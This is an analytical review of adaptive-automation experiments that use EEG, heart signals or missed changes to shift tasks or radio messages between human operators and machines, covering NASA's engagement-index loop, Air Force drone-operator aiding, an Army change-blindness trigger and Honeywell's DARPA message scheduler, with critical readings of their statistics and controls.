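The machine's help can also be too weak to affect the signal. The assistant in the experiment analyzed by Huertas could change how independently it acted and how much it explained. On the statistical model's scale, the largest effect of these changes on workload was 0.301, while the smallest gap between neighboring workload ratings was 0.343. Switching modes was therefore unlikely to lower an operator's workload by even one point out of ten, however accurate the machine's estimate.

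## NASA's loop between brain waves and autopilot

Alan Pope, an engineer and psychologist at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, studied the lapses of attention that occur when people only monitor automation. *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) described a loop that switched a task between a person and a computer based on the person's EEG.

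Psychologists at Old Dominion University tested the loop for NASA on the agency's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program that simulates several cockpit jobs, such as watching gauges and managing fuel. In its tracking task, a circle drifts around the screen and the person uses a joystick to keep it on a cross in the center, much as a pilot holds an aircraft on its path. In automatic mode, the computer keeps the circle in place, as an autopilot would, and the person only watches.

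### The engagement index and the rule

The loop relies on a single number, the engagement index:

index = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Each term is the EEG power in one frequency band. Beta power (13 to 22 Hz) tends to rise when people are alert, while alpha and theta power tend to rise when they relax or grow drowsy. The researchers recorded from four places on the top and back of the head. The factor of 20 only changes the scale, and the index usually falls between 2 and 20.

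In the original system, the computer took over tracking when the index was rising and gave it back when the index was falling. In later versions, the computer tracked while the index was above the person's own average, or baseline, and the person tracked while it was below.

Suppose beta makes up 18% of the recorded power, alpha 24% and theta 16%, so the index is 20 × 18 / (24 + 16) = 9. Suppose also that the index was 8.8 at the previous update and the person's baseline is 10. Under the original rule, the computer takes the task because the index is rising. Under the later rule, the person has to track by hand because the index is below the baseline. If the effort of tracking then raises beta to 21% and lowers alpha to 20% and theta to 15%, the index rises to 12 and the computer takes over.

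The example also shows why the researchers changed the rule. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) explains that the original system could automate a task because engagement had risen slightly, even though it was still low for that person.

Under either rule, the loop both gives people work and takes it away. When engagement drops, it returns the joystick to the person, because having something to do should restore attention. In the experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, people tracked by hand for about half of each session. The researchers suggest that adaptive automation may be more useful for preventing underload than for preventing overload.

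The rule assumes that low engagement means too little work. But *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, a later paper by Stephens, Dehais, Pope and colleagues, points out that people also disengage when a task exceeds their capacity, and the loop would then give them more to do.

### Testing the index by reversing the rule

To choose among several candidate formulas for the index, Pope and his co-authors ran the loop both with the rule described above and with that rule reversed. The original rule is negative feedback, which works like a thermostat. When the index drops, the person gets a task that should raise it, and when it climbs, the computer removes the task. Under this rule, a useful index should hover around one level, with frequent, short switches between modes.

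The researchers reversed the rule to create positive feedback. A drop in the index now put the computer in charge, which should lower engagement further. A useful index should then drift toward an extreme and stay there for a while, making the periods in each mode longer and less regular. If an index is unrelated to the task, reversing the rule should not affect how often the mode changes.

Pope and colleagues tested four candidate indices and three control formulas this way. Beta / (alpha + theta) came closest to the expected pattern. But they had only six subjects and reported results only about the switching itself.

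Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the test with 36 people, 12 for each of three indices. With beta / (alpha + theta), the mode changed more often under negative feedback in all three 16-minute trials. The other two indices, beta / alpha and 1 / alpha, showed no consistent pattern.

Freeman also measured tracking error, which averaged 11.07 under negative feedback and 12.03 under positive feedback. Technical problems left tracking data for only 18 people, six per index. The improvement under negative feedback did not depend significantly on the index, so it may have had little to do with how well an index measured engagement, but the groups were too small to be sure.

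A formula can also pass the feedback test without measuring engagement. The test requires only that the index go up when the person tracks by hand and down when the computer does. Moving a hand reduces alpha-band activity over the nearby motor areas of the brain, and tense muscles can add power in the beta band. Either effect would raise the index during manual tracking, even in someone who wasn't paying attention.

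### The adaptive, yoked and control groups

Negative feedback causes more switches between manual and automated control, which might explain the better tracking even if the EEG contributed nothing. Prinzel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which six pilots tracked better when control switched every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60 seconds. In a follow-up, nine people also tracked best at 15 seconds, although they rated their workload higher.

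The researchers randomly divided 36 students into three groups of 12. In the adaptive group, each person's own EEG controlled the mode switches. Each person in the yoked group received the same switches at the same times as someone in the adaptive group, regardless of the yoked person's own EEG. The control group received about as many switches, at random times.

Some participants completed one 16-minute trial under negative feedback and one under positive feedback, and the others completed two 16-minute trials that followed the schedules taken from those. While tracking, all participants also listened to a tone every second and counted the high ones, which made up a tenth of the total. The computer updated the index every two seconds, using the last 20 seconds of EEG. The baseline came from a period when participants sat quietly, first with their eyes open and then with them closed.

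People in the adaptive group could not refuse a switch or take the task back. The experimenters taught them the two tasks, but the published procedure includes no warning before a switch and no explanation of why it happened.

As the researchers had predicted, the mode changed more often under negative feedback in the adaptive group, an average of 69 times per trial compared with 51 under positive feedback. Under negative feedback, the index averaged 8.12 during manual tracking and 11.83 during automatic tracking, and the pattern reversed under positive feedback. The rule itself produces this pattern. Under negative feedback, the computer tracks only while the index is above the baseline, so even a random number would average higher in automatic mode, and the averages are therefore not evidence for the index. The difference in the number of switches is better evidence, because a random number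 would cause about as many under either rule.

The table gives the group averages across both trials. The workload ratings come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

| Group | Tracking error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Yoked | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Control | 10.45 | 88.5 |

The overall difference in tracking between the groups was barely statistically significant, but the difference in workload was very large. Both came mainly from the negative-feedback trial, in which the adaptive group had less tracking error and lower workload than any group in any other condition. Prinzel and colleagues give no per-trial workload averages for that group that are consistent with their other figures. If the other two groups' ratings hardly changed between trials, as the analysis suggests, the adaptive group must have averaged a little over 40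 under negative feedback and about 85 under positive feedback.

The adaptive group under negative feedback also did best on the tones, counting an average of 94 of the 96 high tones, compared with averages of 83 to 87 in all other conditions. The P300, a brain response roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare event, was at least twice as large in this condition as in any other. It usually shrinks when another task takes up attention, so the larger response suggests that people had more attention to spare for the tones.

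The number and timing of the switches and the time spent tracking by hand can't explain the benefit, because the yoked group had the same schedules as the adaptive group. The benefit appeared only when the system gave people work at low engagement and relieved them of it at high engagement. Under positive feedback, people's own EEG still controlled the switches, but the adaptive group did no better than the others.

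However, the experiment had no group that tracked by hand throughout. The adaptive group may have done better partly because badly timed switches disrupted the yoked and control groups.

### Wilson and Russell's objections

Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell, who studied operator state for the US Air Force, criticized this research in 2007, when they published their own experiment with drone operators. They objected that nobody had validated the index on the tracking task and that theta power can rise with workload. They also pointed out that the mode changed every 14 to 19 seconds and that the researchers measured performance on the same task that the system kept switching and resetting.

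If the circle starts near the center each time a person resumes tracking, more switches mean less error even if the person tracks no better. This could explain Freeman's small advantage for negative feedback, but it doesn't explain why the adaptive group had less error than the yoked group, because both had the same resets at the same moments. The tone-counting results also suggest that resets don't account for the adaptive group's advantage, because the system never switched or reset that task.

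The comparison with the yoked group only partly resolves the objection about validation. If the index had carried no information about the person, switching by it should have worked no better than following someone else's schedule. So it probably carried some, but we can't tell from this comparison whether it reflected engagement, workload or something else that changes during tracking.

Later studies have tested the index more directly, with mixed results. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 29 people working on the same NASA task battery at three levels of difficulty. The engagement index predicted how much people knew about the situation, even after the researchers accounted for workload, task difficulty and performance. This supports Pope's idea that the index reflects involvement in the task, but also suggests that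 it is not simply a measure of workload. In the helicopter simulations by D'Alessandro and colleagues, the index agreed with pilots' workload ratings in one mission but not in another.

The objection about theta is more serious, because a rise in theta could make the loop do the opposite of what an overloaded operator needs. In the earlier example, beta was 18%, alpha 24% and theta 16%, which gave an index of 9. If a harder task raises theta to 26% and lowers alpha to 18%, the index falls to 20 × 18 / (18 + 26), or about 8.2. The person is working harder, but the system treats the lower index as a loss of engagement and leaves the tracking task with them.

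The electrode sites reduce this risk, because theta rises with difficulty mainly at the front of the head and the researchers recorded further back. The good results under negative feedback also suggest that the problem did not dominate in this experiment. But the participants had only a simple tracking task and tones to count, so the yoked group's results cannot show how the index would behave in a pilot dealing with an engine failure and a new approach.

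The yoked design does not isolate the effect of the rapid switching either, because every group experienced it. A pilot who gets the controls back several times a minute must work out each time what the aircraft is doing, which is much harder than re-centering a circle, as the students did. The loop also used the same threshold, the baseline, for both taking the task and returning it.

The timing of the measurement made the problem worse, because each value of the index covered the previous 20 seconds, while a mode lasted about 14 seconds on average under negative feedback. The system therefore often chose the next mode using EEG recorded partly before the last switch.

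### A brain signal or a button

Even if the loop's timing is better than chance, people might do as well by switching on the automation themselves. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested both arrangements in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. They ran two experiments with 40 students each and analyzed data from 36 students in each.

The work was more demanding than in the earlier studies. Participants did the tracking task, kept two fuel tanks at a set level by turning pumps on and off, and monitored four gauges. An automatic system corrected most faults on the gauges, and participants had to catch the ones it missed. They also monitored nine other displays. At the end of each of three 15-minute trials, the screen went blank and participants had to report the values on five of these displays, as the measure of their situation awareness.

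In the first experiment, the engagement index controlled whether tracking was manual or automatic for half the participants, under negative feedback. Their baseline was recorded during 20 minutes of practice on the tasks rather than at rest. In the second experiment, half the participants could press the space bar to automate tracking for 10 seconds, the average length of an automatic period in the first experiment. Each experiment also had yoked partners, who received the same mode changes but could not influence them.

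| | Brain-triggered | Their yoked partners | Button-triggered | Their yoked partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Gauge faults caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Displays recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload rating | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

None of the differences between the brain-triggered group and its yoked partners was statistically significant, and the brain-triggered group had slightly more tracking error. This is a poor result for the index, because Prinzel and colleagues had found clear advantages over a yoked group. Bailey and colleagues point out that Freeman's group, in papers from 1999 and 2000, had found benefits by comparing negative feedback with positive feedback, which is designed to push engagement to extremes. That is a fair explanation for the difference from Freeman's results,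 but it doesn't explain the difference from Prinzel's. The added tasks may have masked an effect on tracking, or the earlier effect, found in groups of 12, may have been partly due to chance.

The first experiment did show one effect on situation awareness. Participants had filled in a questionnaire about their complacency potential, the tendency to trust automation uncritically. Among the yoked participants, the more complacent half recalled fewer of the displays than the less complacent half. In the brain-triggered group, the two halves scored about the same. Bailey and colleagues conclude that the system may help complacent people stay aware. However, in their follow-up comparisons, the only significant differences were between the complacent yoked participants and the two less complacent groups, not between complacent people with and without the brain-triggered system.

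The second experiment had clearer results. People with the button managed the fuel significantly worse than their yoked partners and rated their workload significantly higher. The researchers attribute this to the extra work of monitoring one's own performance and deciding when to ask for help. Those who pressed the button more often also tracked worse and reported more workload, though they may have pressed it because they were already struggling. Most people automated tracking only about 7% of the time, but a few automated it up to 40% of the time.

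Workload was 20% lower with the brain-triggered system than with the button, the only significant difference between the two experiments. Monitoring and situation awareness were about the same. Bailey and colleagues count the lower workload as an advantage of brain-based automation. The result also fits Rouse's argument that an overloaded person has little capacity left to manage an aid.

But the lower workload seems to have come from not having to manage the automation, rather than from the brain signal. Both yoked groups rated their workload close to that of the brain-triggered group, although their switches had nothing to do with their own EEG. The button group's yoked partners also had exactly as much automation as the button group, so the amount of manual tracking can't explain why the button group reported a higher workload. A fixed schedule would have spared people from managing the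 automation without needing EEG.

The 10-second limit may also have put the button at a disadvantage, because people had to keep pressing it to get longer relief. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a longer period, or one that people could set themselves, might have worked better.

### What NASA did with the idea

Pope and his colleagues then developed the loop mainly as a training tool. According to Stephens and colleagues, participants in a 2002 experiment estimated which of six bands of the engagement index they were in. With feedback on their estimates, they learned to identify the band correctly about 70% of the time. When they later worked with the adaptive system, they kept their engagement within a narrower range, so the mode changed less often. They also performed better and reported less workload. In this version, the operator does some of the regulating that the automation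 did before.

Video games that reward players for reaching a target bodily state use the same principle. One of Pope's early patents ties a game's difficulty to the player's attention, and Pope also published on a game-based treatment for attention deficit disorder. NASA lists 21 US patents with Pope as an inventor, covering games, simulators and ways of estimating mental state, and says they have led to 40 commercial licenses.

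For airline training, the Langley group replaced the single index with classifiers that combine several bodily signals. During a simulated flight, the classifiers estimate whether the pilot is in a state such as channelized attention, which means concentrating on one thing and neglecting the rest. The instructor sees the estimates beside video of the flight and discusses them with the trainee afterwards. Stephens and colleagues compare this to the training that teaches pilots to recognize their own symptoms of oxygen shortage. A wrong estimate can mislead the discussion, but it can't take control from the pilot because the system doesn't shift any tasks to a machine. NASA reports that its best method, which uses neural networks, identifies problematic attention states at rates above 0.8.

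The group has also returned to dividing work between people and machines in a NASA patent, *System and method for human operator and machine integration* (Harrivel, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021). It describes a vehicle that assigns tasks to the operator or the computer according to the operator's mental state and skill and the vehicle's condition. The system checks each change against rules for that type of task before making it. It can also calculate a "trust-in-human operator metric" from a longer record of the operator's states. The 1995 loop gave the operator more work when their attention lapsed, whereas under the patent repeated lapses could lower the operator's score and lead the computer to keep the task.

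## Drone operators: help timed by a trained classifier

Wilson and Russell wanted a better way to time help than a fixed formula such as NASA's engagement index. They trained a separate neural network for each operator to recognize when that person had too much to do while supervising several drones. Each network was a classifier that learned from examples how to combine many signals.

They presented early results at a conference in 2004. *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles* (Russell, 2005) then described a full experiment with six operators. The two published a larger experiment, with ten operators, in 2007.

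### Four aircraft, four deadlines

In the simulation that Russell used, one person supervised four uncrewed aircraft attacking air defenses. Each aircraft flew a planned route and captured a radar image of the target area at a set point. The operator downloaded the image, searched it, marked where the weapons should land, switched the weapons on, armed them and authorized their release. The aircraft kept flying while the operator worked, and the attack failed if it reached its release point before the operator had finished.

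Easy images showed six targets of one kind, which the operator could mark on sight. Hard images mixed three kinds of target with different priorities and added decoys, so the operator had to search the whole image and remember where things were before choosing the best six. The operator also received fault messages for all four aircraft and had to remember each fault until prompted for the repair.

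In 2007, ten volunteers each supervised four simulated aircraft. Wilson and Russell tested them at a difficulty level set for the whole group and at one set for each person, where only 25 to 30% of weapon releases succeeded. Individual levels make "high workload" mean roughly the same thing for a novice and an expert. The individual levels also put everyone well past their limit, where help could improve performance the most. In the easy runs of the 2005 experiment, by contrast, operators without help missed only 2 of 48 releases, so even perfect help could hardly have improved the score.

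### Training a network on one person

Russell recorded EEG from five places on the scalp, along with eye movements and heartbeat. The software calculated the power in five frequency bands for each of the five scalp and two eye channels, which gave 35 numbers. It also calculated the time between blinks, the time between heartbeats and an estimate of arousal based on heart rhythm. Every second, the network used these 38 numbers, calculated over the previous five seconds, to classify the operator's workload as low or high.

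The training labels came from the task. Time spent on a hard image counted as high workload, and time spent cruising or on an easy image counted as low.

The network correctly classified about 96% of the data withheld from training, but only 69.5% of the data from new runs. Russell had split the training data at random, although each five-second window shared four seconds with the next, so the withheld data overlapped with data the network had trained on. White and Power exposed the same flaw in other classifiers.

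Accuracy also dropped in the 2007 experiment, but by less. It was 95.7% on withheld training data, 83.6% in new runs at the individual's level of difficulty and 75.5% in new runs at the group's level. Only the figures for new runs indicate how well the network could time help. Accuracy may have been lower at the group's level because that level did not overload everyone. The scoring would count the network as wrong if it correctly recognized that someone was coping.

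One of the six operators in 2005 may have been such a case. This person hit every target with or without help, and the network classified only 13% of the supposedly high-workload time as high. The network did badly when judged against the labels, but this operator didn't need help.

The network may also have relied on muscle tension rather than mental effort. When Russell ranked the inputs by their influence on the classifications, many of the top EEG inputs were high-frequency signals from the edge of the scalp, which may reflect such tension. Facial tension could be a good sign of overload in a quiet laboratory, but it would be less reliable in an operator who is talking or moving around.

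In a separate part of the study, people did either the image task or the fault task alone. Networks identified which task a person was doing with 91.2% accuracy, but they distinguished the easy fault task from the hard one with only 59.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In the main experiment, high workload always coincided with searching a hard image, so the classifier may have detected that activity rather than the workload itself.

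### More time but no decisions

When the network detected high workload in the 2005 experiment, the software slowed the aircraft the operator was working on by 25%. When the estimate returned to low, the aircraft resumed its planned speed. In 2007 the aid slowed the aircraft and also listed the pending messages, so the operator did not have to remember them.

The aid controlled only the aircraft's speed, which it changed without the operator's approval. Russell describes no announcement of the change and no way for the operator to refuse it. Operators still found and marked the targets, armed the weapons and authorized each release. The experiments therefore support relieving an overloaded operator at the right moment, but they provide little evidence about giving the machine more authority over targets or weapons.

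Slowing the aircraft gives the operator more time. If the flight from the image point to the release point normally takes 60 seconds, a 25% reduction in speed extends it to 80. An operator who needs 70 seconds would then finish ten seconds early instead of ten seconds late. In a real attack, the slower aircraft would also spend longer within range of the air defenses, but the experiment's scores did not include this added risk.

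### The same help at random times

Any extra time might improve performance, whether or not the network chose the moment well. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, both experiments included runs with help at random times. Russell recorded the number and length of the periods of help each operator received from the network. In another run, the operator received the same number of periods, with the same lengths, at random moments. In NASA's experiments, by contrast, each yoked participant had followed another person's schedule.

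The table gives the results for the hard runs in 2005.

| | No help | Help timed by the network | Help at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases missed | 12 of 48 (25%) | 2 of 24 (8%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Targets hit | 197 of 288 (68%) | 127 of 144 (88%) | 97 of 144 (67%) |
| Aim points placed per image, out of six | 4.9 | 5.75 | 4.7 |

Operators also rated their workload lower when the network timed the help than in either of the other conditions. The help gave them more time for the images, but they remembered faults no better, giving between 31% and 42% correct answers on the fault task in every condition. Most of their errors were wrong answers rather than missing ones, so they had not abandoned the task.

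The evidence on missed releases is weaker than Russell suggests. Operators missed two of 24 releases with well-timed help and six of 24 with random help. The dissertation reports a probability of 0.0006 that a difference this large would arise by chance, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives about 0.24. The difference in targets hit looks more convincing because it involves more targets, but these are not independent, since an operator who runs out of time on one image can lose several at once.

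The effect in 2007 was much larger. At the difficulty level set for each operator, operators completed 80% of releases when the network timed the help, compared with 30% without help. The same amount of help at random times produced much smaller gains.

The 50% improvement reported in 2007 is a rise of 50 percentage points in successful releases, to about 2.7 times the original rate. The 67% improvement reported in the 2005 dissertation is the relative fall in missed releases, from 25% to 8%. That fall is 17 percentage points, about a third of the 2007 effect.

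### Why random help can hurt a skilled operator

Random help in the 2007 study made skilled operators perform worse, likely because it disrupted their plans. Someone supervising four aircraft has to decide which image to handle first and how long to spend on it, and a skilled operator probably does this by anticipating when each aircraft will arrive. If one aircraft slows down unexpectedly, its deadline may move close to another's, and the operator has to notice the change and make a new plan. A less skilled operator who was already falling behind has less of a plan to disrupt and may still benefit from the extra time.

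Wilson and Russell also compared withdrawing the help as soon as the network's estimate fell with leaving it on once the network had triggered it. If the help stays on, the classifier only has to detect the start of the difficult period. Withdrawing it immediately requires the classifier to be accurate throughout.

In the 2005 recordings, the network's output often switched between high and low while the operator was still working on the same hard image. Withdrawing the help as soon as the output dropped would have made the aircraft speed up and slow down during the search, so the deadline would have been harder to predict. Leaving the help on avoids this but slows the mission, even though the operator may have recovered. Russell considered smoothing the network's output, but that would have delayed the help.

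### What random timing cannot rule out

Random help is a weak baseline in this task, because slowing an aircraft gives the operator more time to search its image only if the slowdown happens between the image point and the release point. An earlier slowdown delays the image and the deadline equally. Random help would therefore often have come too early to be useful, even if the operator's mental state made no difference.

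A simple event trigger might have worked as well as the network. In the 2005 experiment, the software could have slowed an aircraft whenever its operator opened a hard image, without any sensors. The network had learned to recognize those same periods, and it made mistakes that this rule would have avoided. The network could do better only by distinguishing an operator who was struggling with an image from one who was coping with it, and the comparison with random timing does not test whether it did.

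Russell argued that if random help had worked as well as help timed by the network, designers should leave the help on all the time. Random help failed, but constant help might still have worked. It would have given operators more time whenever they needed it, without unpredictable changes in speed, though it would have slowed the whole mission.

Wilson and Russell had criticized the NASA experiments for measuring performance on the same task that the system kept changing. Their own main measure has a related problem, because the aid moved the deadline for a successful release.

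One experiment had six people and the other had ten, so a few unusual operators could affect the results considerably. Both experiments also used one kind of mission and trained each network on it. Classifiers transfer poorly between tasks, so an operator who moved to a different aircraft or job would probably need a new network. The designers would then have to check again whether it timed help well, especially if overload were rarer in the new job.

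### Missed changes as the trigger

A system can also use what the operator fails to notice to decide when to help. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested such a trigger for the US Army without using body sensors.

Sixteen young adults each supervised one uncrewed aircraft and one ground vehicle on five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions. They identified 20 targets in the aircraft's view, each visible for six seconds. When the ground vehicle stopped, they told it whether to continue or take another route. They also acknowledged radio messages addressed to their call sign.

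Eight times per mission, a target that the participant had already identified moved to another place on a map. Participants had to press the space bar when they noticed. People often miss such changes when something else happens on the screen at the same moment, a failure called change blindness. In a preliminary experiment, 16 other people noticed 35.2% of the changes that occurred while they were working with the aircraft, but only 13.3% of those that occurred while the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing.

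After four changes, about halfway through the mission, the software checked how many the participant had noticed. If the participant had noticed fewer than two (below 50%), an automatic recognizer took over identifying targets for the rest of the mission.

This aid took over a whole task, whereas the aid in the Air Force experiments made the work easier but left every task with the operator. Participants received a spoken and written message that the recognizer was available. The published procedure describes no way for them to refuse it or take the task back. They still had to monitor its results, because at the end of the mission they had to choose the best route for a platoon.

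Parasuraman and colleagues compared three conditions. In one, participants identified all the targets themselves. In another, the recognizer took over halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if the participant fell below the threshold. The table gives the scores for the second half of the mission, except for workload, which participants rated at the end.

| | No recognizer | Recognizer for everyone | Recognizer below threshold |
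|---|---|---|---|
| Changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Participants noticed significantly more changes in the adaptive condition than when everyone received the recognizer. The paper reports this gain as 54% in one place and 34% in another. The scores support a gain of 15 percentage points, or about 35% in relative terms. Workload was also significantly lower in the adaptive condition, but scores on the awareness questions did not differ significantly.

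The adaptive trigger is unlikely to have caused these advantages, because participants received almost the same help in the adaptive condition as in the condition where everyone got the recognizer. Nearly everyone fell below the threshold, so the recognizer came on in 60 of the 64 missions in the adaptive condition. In both conditions it came on at the same point in the mission and stayed on until the end. Parasuraman and colleagues also report that the results were the same when they left out the participants who had kept the task. The advantages must have had some other cause, such as chance or an unnoticed difference between the conditions.

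Parasuraman and colleagues argue that the adaptive rule brought weaker operators up to the level of stronger ones. In the first set of easier missions, 13 people received the recognizer and three did not, and afterwards the two groups noticed changes about equally often. But a score based on four changes is partly luck, so people who score unusually low or high tend to score closer to the average the next time. That would bring the groups closer together even without a recognizer.

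The comparison with no recognizer is more persuasive. With the recognizer, participants noticed about twice as many changes on the map, even though relieving them of target identification could have reduced their knowledge of where the targets were. The recognizer freed attention for the map, which participants had a reason to watch because they needed the targets' positions to choose a route.

The awareness questions provide weaker support. They had yes-or-no answers, such as whether there were enemy troops in a particular sector, so guessing would get about 50% right. People without the recognizer scored only 29.7%, which suggests they left many questions unanswered. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from having more time to answer rather than from knowing more. In the preliminary experiment, people with no automation had answered 67% of such questions correctly, slightly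 more than either group with the recognizer.

The experiment also did not measure how well people caught the recognizer's mistakes, because the researchers stopped scoring target identification once the recognizer could take over. Someone who knows the map well may still accept a wrong label on it. Two and a half minutes is also too short to see whether people become less watchful with longer use.

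A trigger based on missed changes needs no electrodes or training for each person, and it measures part of situation awareness directly. But four changes take more than two minutes to collect, while the Air Force network updated its estimate every second. The software also needs a record of which changes the operator noticed. Participants in the experiment pressed a key for each one, and operators on a real mission would have to do the same, adding a task when they may already have too many.

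## Soldiers whose messages were held back when they were overloaded

Honeywell built a system for US soldiers on foot. When a soldier seemed overloaded, it changed which radio messages the soldier heard. It did not give the soldier more time or take over a task, as the machine did in the experiments with drone operators.

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for the work. Its program, officially Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress but better known as Augmented Cognition, ran from 2002 to 2006 with $59 million in funding. Dylan Schmorrow, the Navy psychologist who managed it, told the trade magazine Avionics that computers should detect when a user's memory is full and stop adding to it.

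The first phase tested 20 bodily measures of mental state from 11 research groups. Morrison, Kobus and Brown (2006) describe the second phase in *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress*. Four companies each worked on one limit of human information processing in one military job. DaimlerChrysler studied sensory input in drivers of armored vehicles, Lockheed Martin studied working memory in people directing Tomahawk missiles, Boeing studied the coordination of tasks in drone operators, and Honeywell studied attention in infantry soldiers. All four built systems that delayed or rerouted information.

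The Army expected networked radios to bring far more messages to small units. In interviews, Honeywell's researchers heard about a raid in which a commander missed a radio message that the plan had changed. He found out only when another commander grabbed him. When he then radioed his own troops, they did not respond either.

### Which messages got through

Honeywell developed a program that sorted incoming messages by priority. *The Communications Scheduler* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2005) explains its rules. High-priority messages were urgent and critical to the mission. Medium-priority messages were critical but could wait a little, and low-priority messages were not critical, though they might still matter.

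| Priority | Workload low | Workload high | If the soldier seems to have missed the spoken message |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Spoken, after a tone | Spoken, after a louder tone | Repeated once, after a still louder tone |
| Medium | Spoken, after a different tone | Sent as text to a tablet | Repeated once, after the same tone |
| Low | Spoken, without a tone | Sent as text to a tablet | Not repeated |

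When a message went to the tablet, an icon appeared on a display in the soldier's field of view. The design also allowed the scheduler to delete expired messages.

The machine took over the decision of whether to interrupt the soldier with a message immediately. The soldier still did all the fighting, navigating and commanding, and could open the texts at any time. But the scheduler diverted messages without asking, and the soldier found out afterwards from the icon. This is level 7 on the ten-level scale, where the machine acts and then informs the human.

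A machine that controls what a platoon leader hears has some influence over every order the leader gives, because the leader decides based on that information. Designers often treat this kind of automation as fairly harmless because it handles information rather than decisions. Whoever sets the message priorities also influences the leader's orders. In the experiments, the scenario's designer set the priorities in advance, based on each message's sender and subject.

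The scheduler returned to normal only after workload had fallen and the soldier had read all the diverted messages and pressed a "messages read" button. Dorneich and colleagues wanted to keep soldiers from hearing a message that made sense only together with an earlier one still unread on the tablet.

### From sensors to a switch

The early versions used five gauges. Workload counted as high if any one of three gauges read high: NASA's engagement index, an arousal meter based on heart rhythm, or a stress gauge that combined signals such as pupil size and heart activity. The researchers chose this rule because a gauge might work for one person and not for another. The rule also makes false alarms more likely. If each gauge wrongly read high 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so 27% of the time.

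The other two gauges estimated whether the soldier had enough spare attention to understand a message. One measured the brain's P300 response to the tone before the message, and the other used EEG to estimate mental load. In the first experiment, 12 people played a combat simulation on a desktop computer. *A Joint Human-Automation Cognitive System to Support Rapid Decision-Making in Hostile Environments* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2005) reports that the gauges indicated that a repeat was needed in 72% of the cases where someone failed to acknowledge a message. The scheduler also repeated about 24% of the messages that people had acknowledged. The researchers suggest that some of these people had answered automatically without taking the message in, which is plausible but hard to check.

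Later versions replaced the gauges with a classifier trained on each person's EEG. The switch-off rule made the classifier's false alarms more disruptive, because a single one could divert messages until the soldier had read them all and pressed the button. The detector in the earlier example, which gave about three false alarms a minute, would reactivate the scheduler an average of 20 seconds after the soldier had caught up, even if the soldier had nothing to do.

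### Hold orders during a firefight

The second experiment, described in *Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues, 2005), used a modified version of the video game Quake III. Fourteen men with some experience of shooting games each led a simulated platoon through a hostile city. Two or three high-priority messages told them to wait at a set place or go to a new objective. These arrived during firefights, among many other messages, and anyone who missed one walked into an ambush.

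Without the scheduler, participants responded correctly to 57 of 143 messages (40%). With it, they responded correctly to 114 (80%). Correct answers to questions about mission-critical information rose from 22 of 84 to 49 of 84. Participants did not rate their workload differently, and the enemy did not hit them significantly more or less often. Runs took longer with the scheduler, averaging 965 seconds instead of 469. The researchers had expected this, because people who heard the orders to wait obeyed them.

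This is a large improvement, but the sensors may have contributed little to it. The scheduler also repeated important messages, made their tones louder and showed written summaries of some of them. A system that did this for every important message, without measuring brain activity, might have worked just as well.

The program's official results also need careful reading. Morrison and colleagues credit Honeywell with a 380% improvement in avoiding ambushes, which came from a vibrating belt that showed people which way to go. But the number of ambushes participants ran into fell by 74%, from 19 without the belt to five with it.

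A third experiment tested the timing of messages more directly. Participants stood in a motion-capture laboratory with a prop rifle, shot at enemies and kept several running counts in their heads. The scheduler delayed messages when the gauges indicated that participants were busy remembering the counts. Participants performed more than 150% better on the memory task and reported less workload than when messages were scheduled at random. Dorneich and colleagues mention 12 participants, while Morrison and colleagues report results for ten.

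This is the best evidence that the bodily signals helped. However, as in the drone experiments, random timing is a weak basis for comparison. A simple rule that held messages back whenever the task required counting might have worked as well as the bodily signals.

### Eight men in a field

The team then moved outdoors, to a field behind Honeywell's laboratories in Minneapolis. Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*. Eight male volunteers, none with military experience, walked a familiar route, each playing a platoon leader. They wore an EEG cap and a heart sensor, and carried a radio, a handheld computer for text messages and the main computer in a backpack.

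Recorded voices reported sightings of civilians, enemies and friendly soldiers. Participants had to keep a running total for their own platoon and ignore reports meant for two others. They also tracked three squads, sent the right one forward when all were ready, and solved arithmetic problems that interrupted them twice a minute. In the busy trials, they received 8.7 messages a minute instead of 3.8, including low-priority messages about the wider mission. The scheduler could send the low-priority messages to the handheld as text.

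The table gives the results for the busy trials. Some of the figures come from an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Neuro-Physiologically-Driven Adaptive Automation to Improve Decision Making Under Stress* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2006).

| | Without scheduler | With scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Counts reported correctly | 67.4% | 95.7% |
| Right squad sent forward | 68.2% | 95.8% |
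| Time to respond to an arithmetic alert | 8.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Questions about mission messages answered correctly | 30% | 0% |

The faster response to the arithmetic alerts was not statistically significant. The other three differences were significant, although data-logging problems left awareness scores for only five of the eight men. Participants also rated the busy trials as less demanding with the scheduler.

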